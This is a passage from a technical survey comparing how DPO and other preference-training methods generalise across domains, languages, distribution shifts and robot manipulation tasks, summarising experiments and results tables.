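Karouzos and colleagues also trained models on answers from the Reddit forum AskEngineers and tested them on AskCulinary, a cooking forum. The gaps were small for every method, mostly within 8 points in either direction.

A small gap between performance in the training domain and in a new domain is weak evidence of generalisation if training has barely changed performance. Llama's win rate on cooking questions was 61.4% before training, 60.1% after SFT on engineering answers and 61.5% after DPO on engineering preferences.

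The judge may also have missed some failures. When asked why cooks put vegetables under a roasting turkey, the DPO model gave an answer about fat running off the pan, smoke and oven fires, whereas the untrained model's answer was about flavouring the gravy. The judge tended to accept answers like the DPO model's as helpful. Karouzos and colleagues therefore ran a second judge, instructed to look for a professional cook's manner and penalise engineering jargon. With the second judge, the DPO model's win rate fell from 61.5% to 57.6%.

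An engineering style may not explain all of that drop. A model trained with SFT on real cooking answers before DPO on engineering preferences also lost 2.8 points with the second judge. People who answer questions on a cooking forum don't necessarily write like professionals, so the second judge may have been applying a standard that the forum's own answers don't meet.

For safety, the models were trained on requests related to cybercrime and tested on new requests about violence and physical harm. An automated moderation system measured the share of safe responses. After mixed SFT, OLMo 3 trained with DPO responded safely to 83% of cybercrime requests and 66% of violent ones, compared with 45% and 43% with GRPO. DPO again had the larger gap between domains and the better result in the new one. With Llama, however, DPO, PPO and GRPO all scored between 40% and 44% on violent requests.

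DPO also caused one of the study's worst failures. SFT on safe responses written by a larger model had made OLMo 3 safe on 99.78% of cybercrime requests and 95.64% of violent ones. DPO then reduced these figures to 74.52% and 63.14%. With KTO and ORPO, both figures stayed above 95%, and DPO did not cause similar drops in Llama.

Domain shift cannot explain this failure, because both training stages used requests about violence and physical harm. The larger fall was on the kind of request the model had just trained on. The failure resembles the result of the refusal experiment by Razin and colleagues, in which DPO on safety data made models less likely to refuse. Likelihood displacement could be the cause here too, but Karouzos and colleagues did not measure it.

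### Making preference pairs for the new domain

Developers often have prompts from a new domain but no preference labels. Pseudo-labelling uses a model to generate the missing labels. Karouzos and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B write three responses to each prompt in the target domain. In every pair, they labelled the Llama response as preferred and the dataset's original response as rejected.

Training on synthetic data from the larger model gave the highest win rates on news. Llama 3.1 8B reached 83.4% with SFT on this data, 83.0% with KTO, 82.4% with ORPO, 80.2% with GRPO and 78.5% with DPO. Imitating the larger model therefore worked better than DPO. With a tenth of the synthetic data, DPO still reached 77.1%.

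Most of the improvement came from training on news rather than from the quality of the larger model's writing. To separate the two effects, Karouzos and colleagues also made synthetic pairs for Reddit posts. DPO on these pairs raised the win rate on news from 58.1% to 62.9%, and switching to synthetic news pairs raised it by another 15.6 points.

These win rates probably overstate the improvement for human readers. In a check of 200 synthetic news pairs, the judge, GPT-5-nano, preferred the larger model's summary to the original one 96.5% of the time, so a student that copied the larger model's style would do well with this judge. The judge agreed with human annotators about as often as they agreed with one another, but that comparison covered only the engineering and cooking questions.

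The students also copied the larger model's stock phrasing. After DPO on synthetic news pairs, Llama's summaries of articles about food trends, a Greek island and football technology all opened with "The article discusses" and continued in much the same way. An exact search for this template found it in about 10% of Llama's summaries, close to the larger model's 10.5%, but in only 0.2% of the human-written ones. The judge's scores did not reveal the problem because each summary was fluent when read on its own.

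### Loss of variety

To measure this effect, Karouzos and colleagues generated 16 summaries of each of 500 news articles. They converted each summary into a vector representing its meaning and calculated one minus the average similarity between the vectors. A score of zero means all 16 summaries say the same thing.

| Training data | SFT | DPO | KTO | ORPO | GRPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
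| Reddit only | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| Mixed SFT, then Reddit preferences | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Synthetic news data | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.22 |

With synthetic data, the summaries lost almost all their variety under both SFT and DPO, so the data caused the drop, not DPO's loss function. PPO and GRPO kept more variety, perhaps because they train the student on its own outputs and use the larger model's responses only to train a reward model. When the training data came only from Reddit, however, PPO's summaries were slightly less varied than DPO's.

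In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) traced the loss of diversity through a full training pipeline. They tested versions of OLMo 3 7B saved after each stage on 15 tasks, ranging from mathematics to story writing. The Think version writes out its reasoning before it answers, while the Instruct version answers directly. The table shows how much each stage changed the diversity of the answers, as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

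| Version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

SFT removed more variety than DPO in both versions. The SFT data came from only two models for Think and from a wider range of sources for Instruct. Karouzos and colleagues argue that DPO removed little variety from Think because SFT had left little to remove. This explains only part of the difference between the versions, since DPO also removed a smaller share of the remaining variety from Think (4 of 38 points) than from Instruct (23 of 62). The two versions used different preference pairs, which may account for the rest.

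Less variety can be an improvement if the missing answers were wrong. On short programming problems, only 38% of the total loss of variety remained among correct programs. On a test of following precise instructions, the share was 83%, so most of the variety lost there was among good answers. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025), which tested models with up to 70 billion parameters, found that preference-trained models produce more variety among high-quality outputs.

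### Safety on unfamiliar datasets

Safety training with DPO has transferred well in some other tests. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2025) compares several methods of training a LLaMA 7B model on a mix of general and safety preferences, after SFT on general instructions. The table shows how often each model complied with harmful requests from the training dataset's test split and from two unfamiliar datasets, BeaverTails and DataAdvisor.

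| Method | Familiar | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 17.4% | 57.9% | 91.4% |
| DPO | 1.9% | 12.6% | 2.6% |
| PPO | 6.1% | 18.0% | 0.4% |
| KTO | 4.5% | 31.2% | 37.1% |
| ORPO | 7.4% | 39.0% | 50.1% |
| Best of 16 | 13.3% | 54.0% | 88.1% |

On the unfamiliar datasets, models trained with DPO were about as safe as those trained with PPO and much safer than those trained with KTO or ORPO. DPO, KTO and ORPO are all offline methods, so training on a fixed dataset was not enough by itself to make models unsafe on unfamiliar data. None of these models wrongly refused more than about 2% of harmless requests.

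The "best of 16" method takes 16 answers from the SFT model and keeps the one that PPO's reward model scores highest. It did little better than SFT on the unfamiliar datasets, probably because the 16 answers rarely included a safe one.

The SFT model is a weak baseline because it had no safety training. It is also unclear how unfamiliar the new datasets were, since safety datasets tend to cover overlapping kinds of harm, as Janiak and colleagues acknowledge. One drawback of DPO was that it often made answers to harmless requests wordier than the SFT model's.

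A smaller study also found that safety training transferred. *Safety Is Not Universal* (2026) describes training a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO, using refusals by Google's Gemini as the preferred responses and Llama's own harmful answers as the rejected ones. The training data left out one demographic group. The share of safe responses to roughly 2,000 harmful prompts about that group still rose from 32% to 73%. The study did not test another training method on the same pairs, so it doesn't show whether DPO transfers better or worse than the alternatives.

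*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) reports the opposite result for a 1-billion-parameter model built for Brazilian Portuguese. In one DPO run, the model ranked its training pairs almost perfectly but refused none of 16 harmful requests held out from training. In an earlier run, its answers did not change even on the training prompts, so there was no new behaviour to generalise. Its developers blame a strong initial tendency to comply and a small dataset. As in the experiment with Hamiltonian cycles, ranking pairs accurately did not make the policy write good responses.

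### From English to other languages

Some of what models learn from DPO carries over to new languages, even though a new language is a large prompt shift. Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, trained several multilingual models on 24,576 English pairs, each containing a toxic and a non-toxic continuation of the same text. They tested the models on prompts in 17 languages, generating 25 short continuations per prompt. The table shows how often at least one of the 25 was toxic.

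| Model | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| mGPT 1.3B | 46.8% | 3.9% |
| BLOOM 1.7B | 45.6% | 6.3% |
| BLOOM 7.1B | 49.2% | 14.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 55.5% | 21.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 64.2% | 20.1% |
| Aya 23 8B | 56.8% | 23.2% |

The larger models improved less, but Li and colleagues trained less than 2% of those models' parameters, whereas they trained all the parameters in the two smallest models. This difference in training probably explains the smaller improvement better than model size does.

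To explain the transfer, they looked inside mGPT at the multilayer perceptrons, the parts of the network that process each token's internal representation separately. For a representation x, the output of one of these layers is

Σⱼ a(kⱼ · x) vⱼ

Each neuron j has a key vector kⱼ and a value vector vⱼ. The dot product kⱼ · x measures how well the text so far matches the pattern that the neuron detects. The function a turns this match into an activation, which is large for a good match and close to zero for a poor one. The layer then scales the value vector by the activation and adds it to the representation, which makes some next tokens more likely.

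Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on English comments to find a direction in the model's representations that corresponds to toxicity. Of the 100 value vectors closest to that direction, 36 belonged to neurons that became active after toxic English prompts. Several of these vectors promoted words with related meanings in many languages, such as sexual terms in English, Spanish and Russian. Reducing the activation of these 36 neurons, out of 196,608, lowered average toxicity across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032 without training the model.

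After DPO on English pairs, the same neurons became less active in every language. A plausible explanation for the transfer is that English training suppresses neurons that are also active in other languages. The intervention shows that these neurons influence toxicity, but not how much of DPO's effect comes from suppressing them.

If this account is right, transfer should be stronger for languages that the model represents much as it represents English. Li and colleagues tested this with 200 translated prompts, measuring how often they could use a sentence's representation to identify its English translation. Toxicity fell more in languages where this accuracy was higher, with a correlation of 0.73. Spanish, Dutch and other related languages improved the most, while Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech, which had the least text in mGPT's pretraining data, improved the least.

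The result may not extend to other kinds of safety. Li and colleagues cite earlier studies in which training models to refuse malicious instructions transferred poorly between languages. Their own test used continuations of only 20 tokens, scored by an automated toxicity detector. DPO also made the text less fluent and, with the larger models, less varied.

Improvements from GRPO, like those from DPO, can transfer between languages. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026) describes models trained in one of 11 languages and tested in the others. Much of the improvement carried over, but training in another language was less effective for Swahili and Telugu, which have less training data.

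Developers can use this transfer to make preference pairs for languages that lack them. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment*. They took a model already trained with DPO in English and used its implicit reward to rank answers in other languages. The rankings then became training data for another round of DPO.

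*CroCo* (2026) describes a similar approach with an explicit reward model, trained only on English preferences but built on a multilingual model. The reward model scored answers the policy had written in several languages. DPO on the resulting pairs improved performance in most of the languages, whereas SFT caused both models in the study to lose existing abilities. DPO depends only on the difference between two rewards, so if the reward model scores every Swahili answer 2 points too low, the error cancels when both answers in a pair are in Swahili.

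### Other subjects and media

Direct comparisons of DPO and GRPO in other fields do not rank them consistently. *Delving into RL for Image Generation with CoT* (2025) compared them on text-to-image models. DPO outperformed GRPO by an average of 11.53% on the benchmark that matched the training data, but GRPO did better on a different benchmark. In the Reddit-to-news test, when Llama trained only on Reddit data, DPO also led on Reddit and GRPO led on news, though by less than a point on news. After mixed SFT, DPO led in both domains.

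*StatLLaMA* (2026) found a different pattern when adapting a language model to statistics. GRPO modestly improved the model's performance in statistics but often damaged its general abilities. DPO preserved or restored general reasoning while keeping the specialist knowledge. This was not a controlled comparison, because the developers tried DPO after GRPO gave disappointing results and applied the two methods to partly different SFT models.

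Preference training can also fail in a new domain because it changes the model too little. *Beyond Under-Alignment* (2024) tested several preference methods for making models more factual. Accuracy on questions from unfamiliar domains barely improved and sometimes fell. The researchers compared the models' next-token probabilities before and after training and concluded that the main cause was under-alignment, meaning that training had too little effect on how the models answered these questions. A stronger KL penalty would probably not fix this, since it limits how far training moves the model from its starting point.

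Most of the controlled tests use models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and Karouzos and colleagues caution that larger models may generalise differently. *Tulu 3* (2024) describes a safeguard that would make tests of larger models more reliable. Its developers used a development set of benchmarks to guide their decisions and an unseen set only to evaluate finished models.

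## Training against a range of possible shifts

Synthetic preference pairs about news greatly improved the news summaries of DPO-trained models, but developers can make such pairs only if they know where people will use the model. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) needs less advance knowledge. The developer defines a set of possible shifts and trains the policy to do as well as it can on the worst of them.

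### The worst distribution in a set

DRO replaces DPO's average loss on the recorded pairs with a nested problem:

min over π of max over Q of E_Q[loss(π)], for all Q with D(Q, P) ≤ ρ

Here P is the distribution of the training pairs, Q is a shifted distribution, and E_Q is the average over pairs drawn from Q. D measures the distance between two distributions, and the radius ρ is the largest distance allowed. When ρ is zero, Q must equal P, and the result is ordinary DPO. A larger radius allows more severe shifts, but the policy may then do worse on typical data to limit its losses on data that may never arrive. Dong (2026), in *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, lists this loss of average performance among the limitations of robust DPO. Dong also points out that the shifts the training protects against depend on the kind of set as well as its radius.

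Suppose D is the KL divergence of Q from P. This divergence is infinite if Q includes any pair that is missing from the dataset, so Q can only change how much each recorded pair counts. In the worst case, the weight of pair i is proportional to

exp(lossᵢ / T)

where the temperature T depends on the radius. A larger radius means a lower temperature. For two pairs with losses of 0.2 and 1.2, a temperature of 1 gives weights of about 0.27 and 0.73. Training then minimises a weighted loss of 0.93 instead of the plain average of 0.70. The corresponding radius is about 0.11. At a temperature of 0.1, nearly all the weight goes to the second pair.

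The Wasserstein distance instead measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. A Wasserstein set can include prompts and responses that appear nowhere in the data, provided they are close to recorded ones. For a small radius, and with distance measured as a root mean square, the worst case is approximately

average loss + ρ · √(average squared slope)

where the slope is how quickly the loss rises as an example moves in the worst direction. If the same two pairs have slopes of 3 and 1, a radius of 0.1 adds 0.1 × √5, or about 0.22. Most of this comes from the first pair, which has a low loss but a steep slope. The KL set would give that pair little weight.

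Text consists of discrete tokens, so it cannot change by arbitrarily small amounts. Practical methods instead change the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens inside the network. A small change to an embedding may not correspond to any real rewording, and Dong warns that the chosen distance may not match what people regard as similar.

### The worst-off group

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, build the set from known groups of people. Q can be any mixture of the groups' preference data, and the worst mixture consists entirely of the group with the highest loss. Training therefore minimises

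max over groups g of (average DPO loss on group g)

Each prompt includes a group label, so the policy can learn to answer different groups differently. This requires knowing a user's group when the model is in use.

The algorithm keeps a weight for every group. At each step, it draws a random pair and multiplies the weight of that pair's group by exp(η · loss · N/N_g), where η is a step size, N is the total number of pairs and N_g is the number in that group. It rescales the weights to sum to one, then takes a DPO step proportional to the group's weight times N/N_g. The factor N/N_g compensates for drawing small groups less often. If two groups start with equal weights and their losses stay at 0.3 and 0.9, then with η = 0.01 their weights will be about 0.35 and 0.65 after 100 steps.

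In simulations with two groups and 300 preference pairs, the method had a lower worst-group loss than DPO. It also beat a version of DPO that gives small groups extra weight, though by less when the groups differed mainly in size.

To test the robust method on real opinions, Ramesh and colleagues trained the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. They treated the most popular answer in a country as preferred and another answer, picked at random, as rejected. The robust method raised the worst group's accuracy and narrowed the gaps between groups. However, the experiment used IPO's loss and compared the method with ordinary IPO, so it does not measure a gain over DPO.

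Jian and Yang compared a version of the method with plain DPO and found little benefit for the worst-off group. When the mix of groups changed, their version raised worst-group accuracy by 0.6 percentage points with Qwen2.5 0.5B and barely changed it with Llama 3.2 1B. But their groups were clusters of similar texts, and the same scoring rule labelled all of them. The method might help more where groups of people disagree.

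Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that their method offers little advantage when groups are equally large and equally hard to learn, and that concentrating on the worst group can lower average performance. They propose a setting that balances average performance against performance on the worst group.

A high loss can also come from disagreement within a group, which no policy can remove. If 95% of one group agree on each pair but only 60% of another do, the lowest achievable losses are about 0.20 and 0.67. The algorithm would keep shifting weight towards the divided group long after the policy had learned all it could from that group.

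### Shifts without known groups

Many datasets do not record who preferred what. Xu and colleagues divided the preference distribution into prompts, outputs and labels, but developed two methods that treat it as a whole. KLDPO applies the exponential weights above to each batch of pairs. WDPO adds a penalty on the slope of the loss with respect to the embeddings, which slows training because it requires a second gradient calculation.

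Their theory gives the robust methods a weaker guarantee than DPO has. For a simple class of policies, the bound on the error in the policy's parameters shrinks as n^(−1/4) for n preference pairs, compared with n^(−1/2) for DPO. Halving the bound therefore takes 16 times as much data instead of four times. Xu and colleagues leave open whether a better analysis could remove this difference.

In their first experiment, they trained GPT-2 on preferences that rewarded text expressing fear much more than text expressing anger, then gradually reversed the emphasis in testing. DPO's performance dropped sharply as the test moved towards anger, while WDPO and KLDPO remained stable. A policy that had learned less about fear would also have been more stable. The experiment does not rule out this simpler explanation, because all three methods used the same β of 0.1.

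A second experiment trained Llama 3.2 1B on two qualities at a time, such as truthfulness and complexity, and scored its answers on five measures, including some not used in training. Both robust methods beat DPO on all five.

The largest gains were in a third experiment, which tested general ability. The table shows accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B, in percent, alongside Jian and Yang's plain DPO run on the same model.

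| Benchmark | DPO, Xu and colleagues | KLDPO, Xu and colleagues | DPO, Jian and Yang |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 62 | 75 | 75.4 |
| MATH (hard problems) | 3 | 22 | 19.5 |
| MuSR (multistep reasoning) | 44 | 36 | 38.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 33 | 37 | 36.8 |
| BBH (varied reasoning) | 50 | 51 | 51.1 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 29 | 31 | 30.0 |

KLDPO appears to improve mathematics scores enormously, but the DPO baseline was unusually poor. It scored 3%, below the 8% that the 1-billion-parameter model scored after DPO. Jian and Yang's plain DPO came within 3 points of KLDPO on every benchmark, though they used different training data and a β of 0.1, whereas Xu and colleagues used 0.01. Much of KLDPO's advantage may therefore come from limiting the damage of a low β. At β = 0.01 and a temperature of 0.01, KLDPO gives a pair with a log-ratio gap of zero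 about 130 times the weight of a pair with a gap of 10. Pairs that the policy has already learned therefore have almost no effect on training, which should limit the growth of their gaps, somewhat like IPO's finite target.

The same weighting is risky when labels are wrong. Suppose a policy ranks ten similar pairs correctly, but one of them has the wrong label. If the loss is 0.2 on each of the nine correctly labelled pairs, it is about 1.7 on the mislabelled one. Ordinary DPO gives the mislabelled pair 10% of the weight, while KLDPO gives it 33% at a temperature of 1 and 69% at a temperature of 0.5. Dong describes the same danger when DRO is applied to contrastive learning, which trains a model to tell similar examples from dissimilar ones. The benchmark experiment reveals little about this risk because each pair matched the highest-scoring of ten answers with the lowest-scoring one, so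 few labels were doubtful.

A KL set protects against a preference shift only if some recorded votes already express the new preference. If every annotator chose the formal answer, no reweighting of their votes can represent users who prefer the casual one.

### Separate limits for groups, prompts and preferences

Jian and Yang's method, TPO, gives each of three kinds of shift its own radius. For groups, it limits how far the weights can move from the training proportions. With an 80/20 split and a radius of 0.1, the smaller group's weight can rise to at most 30%. For prompts, it moves the embeddings in the direction that raises the loss, while keeping both responses fixed. For preferences, it lets up to a fraction ρ of each label flip. If m is the implicit reward margin, the worst-case loss is

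−log σ(m) + ρ · max(m, 0)

Each training step adjusts the prompts, then the group weights, then the policy.

For positive margins, the preference part is identical to the label smoothing already used to correct for noisy labels, with ρ as the assumed error rate. It therefore makes the policy less certain of the recorded preferences, but does not prepare it for people who hold the opposite ones. The best margin still favours the recorded choice when ρ is below 0.5, but at 0.5 or above it is zero and the policy learns no preference from the pair, which is an extreme case of the drawback of a large radius.

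TPO's set of possible shifts excludes response shift because the responses in an offline dataset are fixed. TPO therefore doesn't directly protect against the policy drifting towards outputs that nobody compared.

Jian and Yang tested TPO on short social-media posts. Language models continued each post from its first four tokens, and a scoring model that mainly rewarded fear picked the best and worst of eight completions. Each of the four tests then changed the mix of six text clusters, replaced up to one word per prompt with a synonym, switched the main reward from fear to anger, or combined all three changes. The table shows the share of pairs each method ranked correctly, averaged over these tests.

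| Method | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 82.6% | 87.6% |
| WDPO | 84.0% | 86.8% |
| TPO, groups only | 82.7% | 87.9% |
| TPO, prompts only | 84.2% | 88.0% |
| TPO, preferences only | 83.4% | 88.3% |
| TPO, all three | 85.2% | 88.7% |

WDPO beat DPO under every shift with Qwen but did slightly worse than DPO under every shift with Llama. TPO beat DPO on average with both models, and also with two 3-billion-parameter models, by 4.0 and 5.2 percentage points. However, DPO was less accurate with these larger models than with the smaller ones from the same families, which suggests that DPO's settings did not suit the larger models.

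These tests closely match the shifts that TPO assumes, yet its parts did not specialise as expected. With Llama 3.2 1B, the preference part did slightly better than the group part when the groups changed, and slightly better than the prompt part when the prompts changed. With Qwen, the prompt part did best of the three when preferences changed.

TPO also improved Llama's accuracy on unshifted data by 1.8 points, compared with 1.1 points under shift, so Llama's generalisation gap grew slightly. The gap shrank for the two Qwen models. At least some of the benefit therefore looks like ordinary regularisation, which would help with or without a shift. All these figures measure how well the policy ranks pairs, which can improve while the answers it generates get worse.

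On the general benchmarks, TPO's best setting raised Llama 3.1 8B's instruction-following score from 75.4% to 79.6% and changed the other five scores by at most 1.2 points. Llama 3.2 1B averaged 28.3% with DPO, 28.0% with WDPO and 28.8% with TPO.

Jian and Yang also flipped between 10% and 40% of the training labels. rDPO, which assumes random flips, did best when the flips were random. A more damaging attack flipped the labels of the pairs with the clearest differences in quality, and TPO did best when the rate of these flips was high. In their main tests, moderate values of the preference radius helped, but accuracy could fall when the radius was too large.

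### Learning from several reward models

Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, take a different route. They train an explicit reward model on the preference data, then fit DPO's implicit reward to it by minimising

(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) − β · h(y₁, y₂))²

where r is the explicit reward and h is the log-ratio gap between the two outputs. At β = 0.1, a reward difference of 2 gives a target gap of 20, and a difference of 0.5 gives a target of 5. The targets are finite, as in IPO, but they vary with how much better the reward model considers one output to be.

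This loss needs no preference labels, so developers can add pairs of outputs that nobody has compared. If the pairs cover every possible output, the policy that minimises the loss is RLHF's optimal policy for the same reward model. Reusing only the original pairs, which Fisch and colleagues describe as a natural choice, does not solve the coverage problem. The reward model can be larger than the policy, and it needs to score the training pairs only once.

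A single reward model may share the biases of its training data. Fisch and colleagues therefore use a family of models and look for the policy whose improvement over the reference policy is greatest under the least favourable model. In practice, they minimise

min over i of (distillation loss for reward model i) + γ · KL(π₀ ‖ π)

The policy has to match only one of the reward models, and the second term favours one that requires little change from the reference policy. Choosing the family involves the same trade-off as choosing the radius. A small family may contain no good model, but in a very varied one some model will penalise almost any change, so the policy stays close to the reference.

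Their main experiment added a length bias to a dataset of Reddit summaries. They relabelled the data with a reward model so that they could treat its scores as the true measure of quality. They selected training sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time. With unbiased data, distillation performed about as well as DPO and IPO. With biased data, it did significantly better, especially in its pessimistic forms.

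The family was well suited to this bias because Fisch and colleagues trained its five reward models on subsets that differed in how often the longer summary won (20%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 80% of the time). A developer would have had reason to build that family only if they already suspected a length bias, in which case they could have used the simpler length correction that Park and colleagues proposed.

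## Evidence from robot manipulation

A robot's actions help to determine its next input, because moving its arm changes the next camera image. This makes several of the problems described so far harder to avoid than in summarisation, where the article stays the same whatever the language model writes.

Most recent studies use vision-language-action (VLA) models, which take a camera image and a written instruction, such as "put the carrot on the plate", and output a movement command. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenVLA, a widely used open model built on the language model Llama 2 7B. OpenVLA splits the range of each number in a command into 256 bins, and each bin replaces a rarely used token in Llama 2's vocabulary. The model therefore generates movements in the same way as words, so developers can apply DPO with few changes.

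### How small errors compound

After SFT on demonstrations, a robot policy can act correctly in the states (arrangements of the robot and its surroundings) that the demonstrator reached. Suppose it makes a mistake in 0.1% of these states, and a mistake leads to unfamiliar states where every later action is also wrong. It then takes an average of 4.9 wrong actions in a task of 100 steps and 18.8 in a task of 200 steps, so doubling the task's length nearly quadruples the number of errors. If the policy could recover immediately, the averages would be 0.1 and 0.2.

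Liu and colleagues saw the effects in a simulated task in which a robot arm picks up an object and puts it on a plate. A policy trained on 16,000 demonstrations succeeded 78% of the time under training conditions, but only 29% when the object jumped to a new place during the attempt. The policy carried on despite the change, probably because no demonstration included such a jump.

A preference dataset also records only the states that an earlier policy or a human operator reached, and DPO changes the policy without checking which states the new policy reaches. A response shift can therefore cause a prompt shift, even if the room, objects and instruction are the same as in training.

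### Preferences between whole attempts

A trajectory is the full sequence of observations and actions in one attempt. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *GRAPE*, extend DPO by treating each trajectory as a single output. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of the policy's actions and the probabilities that the surroundings respond as they did. The surroundings respond to a given action in the same way whichever policy chose it, so their part cancels when the policy's probability is divided by the reference policy's. The log-ratio of a trajectory ζ is then a sum over its steps:

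R(ζ) = Σₜ log [π(aₜ | oₜ, q) / π₀(aₜ | oₜ, q)]

where oₜ is the observation at step t, aₜ is the action and q is the instruction. For a preferred trajectory ζ⁺ and a rejected one ζ⁻, the loss is

−log σ( β [R(ζ⁺) − R(ζ⁻)] )

(Zhang and colleagues call this method TPO, but it is unrelated to Jian and Yang's method of the same name.)

The derivation requires both trajectories to start from the same state, because the partition function depends on that state and would not cancel otherwise. A language model can easily answer the same prompt twice, but with a real robot someone has to put every object back where it was, and some changes, such as a spilled drink, can't be undone. The derivation is also exact only if the same action in the same state always has the same result, because a policy can choose its actions but can't make a lucky outcome of those actions more likely.

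A preference between trajectories does not show which action was wrong. Suppose two attempts take 50 steps each, β is 0.1 and the loss has fallen to 0.513, which corresponds to a log-ratio gap of 4. The loss is the same whether the policy has learned to avoid the one bad grasp that caused the failure, with the whole gap on that step, or has changed slightly at every step, with an average gap of 0.08. The gradient also weights every action in the failed attempt equally, so it lowers the probability of sound movements along with that of the mistake. The effect on sound movements can cancel out if successful attempts contain them too, but that may take many pairs, and robot datasets are often small.

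*FlowPRO* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses human corrections to tackle both problems. When an operator sees that the robot is about to fail, the robot rewinds to a point just before the error. The operator restores the scene to match the earlier camera image, shown in a headset, and then guides the arm through the correct movement. This produces a failed and a corrected trajectory from the same starting state. For each later state in the failed trajectory, the method computes a smooth path from that state to the corrected trajectory and treats this path as the preferred action. The policy therefore gets feedback on individual states as well as on the outcome.

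### PPO against DPO on one task

Liu and colleagues compared PPO, GRPO and DPO on their simulated pick-and-place task, starting from OpenVLA and using two random seeds per experiment. For DPO, they used the trajectory-level loss and inferred preferences from a sparse reward of 0.1 for grasping and holding the right object and 1 for placing it successfully. PPO outperformed GRPO and DPO, neither of which learned the task well.

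The paper suggests that DPO did worse than PPO because the reward was too sparse to distinguish better trajectories from worse ones, and because the recorded trajectories differed too much from those the robot produced when acting on its own. These are hypotheses, since no experiment separated the two explanations, for instance by giving DPO a more detailed score or fresh pairs. GRPO also did worse than PPO even though it collects fresh trajectories, so a fixed dataset is not the only possible cause of poor results on this task.

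The study's main tests of generalisation compare PPO with SFT and leave DPO out. The table shows success rates averaged over three random seeds.

| Test | SFT | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Training conditions | 78.1% | 93.8% |
| Unseen tables | 71.9% | 84.4% |
| Unseen objects | 45.3% | 71.4% |
| New instruction wording | 67.2% | 89.1% |
| New object and plate positions | 56.8% | 80.7% |
| New starting pose for the robot | 33.9% | 79.7% |
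| Object moved during the attempt | 28.6% | 74.5% |

PPO's advantage over SFT was largest when the robot started in an unfamiliar pose or had to correct its course. The robot's attempts during PPO training had covered a wider area and more gripper angles than the demonstrations, which came from a motion planner. On unseen tables, PPO had a larger generalisation gap than SFT (9.4 points against 6.2) but still had a higher success rate.

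These results do not measure how DPO generalises. DPO may not share SFT's weaknesses, because it also learns from failed attempts. It may also lack PPO's strengths, because it does not generate new attempts during training.

### Gains on unfamiliar tasks

Zhang and colleagues got better results from trajectory-level DPO, also starting from OpenVLA. In their method, GRAPE, the current policy attempts each task five times. GRAPE then scores each attempt on whether it succeeded, how likely the policy was to produce it, and how well it met automatically written criteria. To write these criteria, a vision-language model splits the task into stages, such as grasping a grape and moving it to a bowl, and a language model writes a cost function for each stage. The attempts with the highest and lowest scores form a preference pair. After an epoch of training, the cycle repeats with the updated policy.

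The baselines were two robot policies, OpenVLA and Octo, after SFT on the same data, and a version of DPO that uses preferences at each step. The table shows success rates. GRAPE's simulation figures are for the first round.

| Test | Octo, SFT | OpenVLA, SFT | OpenVLA, step-level DPO | GRAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Simulation** | | | | |
| Familiar tasks | 24.0% | 28.0% | 32.0% | 43.0% |
| Unseen objects | 14.0% | 32.7% | 34.7% | 40.7% |
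| New sizes and shapes | 25.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% | 41.8% |
| New instruction wording | 11.5% | 28.0% | 34.5% | 47.0% |
| **Real robot** | | | | |
| Familiar tasks | 20.0% | 45.0% | 50.0% | 67.5% |
| New backgrounds | 6.0% | 38.0% | 44.0% | 56.0% |
| New backgrounds and distracting objects | 3.3% | 30.0% | 40.0% | 53.3% |
| Unseen objects | 5.0% | 25.0% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Different actions | 4.3% | 24.3% | 30.0% | 35.7% |
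| New instruction wording | 0% | 45.0% | 45.0% | 50.0% |
| Instructions about left and right | 0% | 20.0% | 33.3% | 46.7% |

Much of what the policy learned carried over to new conditions. On the real robot, GRAPE beat SFT by 22.5 percentage points on familiar tasks and by 27.5 points with unseen objects. The benefit was less consistent for new wording, at 19 points in simulation but only 5 on the real robot. Each real-robot category had 30 to 70 attempts, so the result for any one category could easily be off by 10 points. Over all 300 attempts, GRAPE succeeded 50.3% of the time, step-level DPO 39.3% and SFT 32.3%.

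Repeating the cycle added little to the average success rate in simulation, which was 43.1% after one round, 44.8% after two and 44.9% after three. The rate for unseen objects did not improve after the first round. The first round already used attempts by the policy being trained, so these figures do not show how GRAPE would perform with another model's data.

Some of the tests may be more familiar than their labels suggest. Five of the seven "different actions" tasks involve pressing buttons or knocking objects over, and both the demonstrations and the preference data included tasks of these kinds. On the other two, which involve folding a towel, GRAPE succeeded in 5 of 20 attempts and step-level DPO in 3. In simulation, the preference data contained 80 trajectories at five per task, which implies 16 tasks. Only four tasks were familiar, so some of the preference data may have come from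 the test variants.

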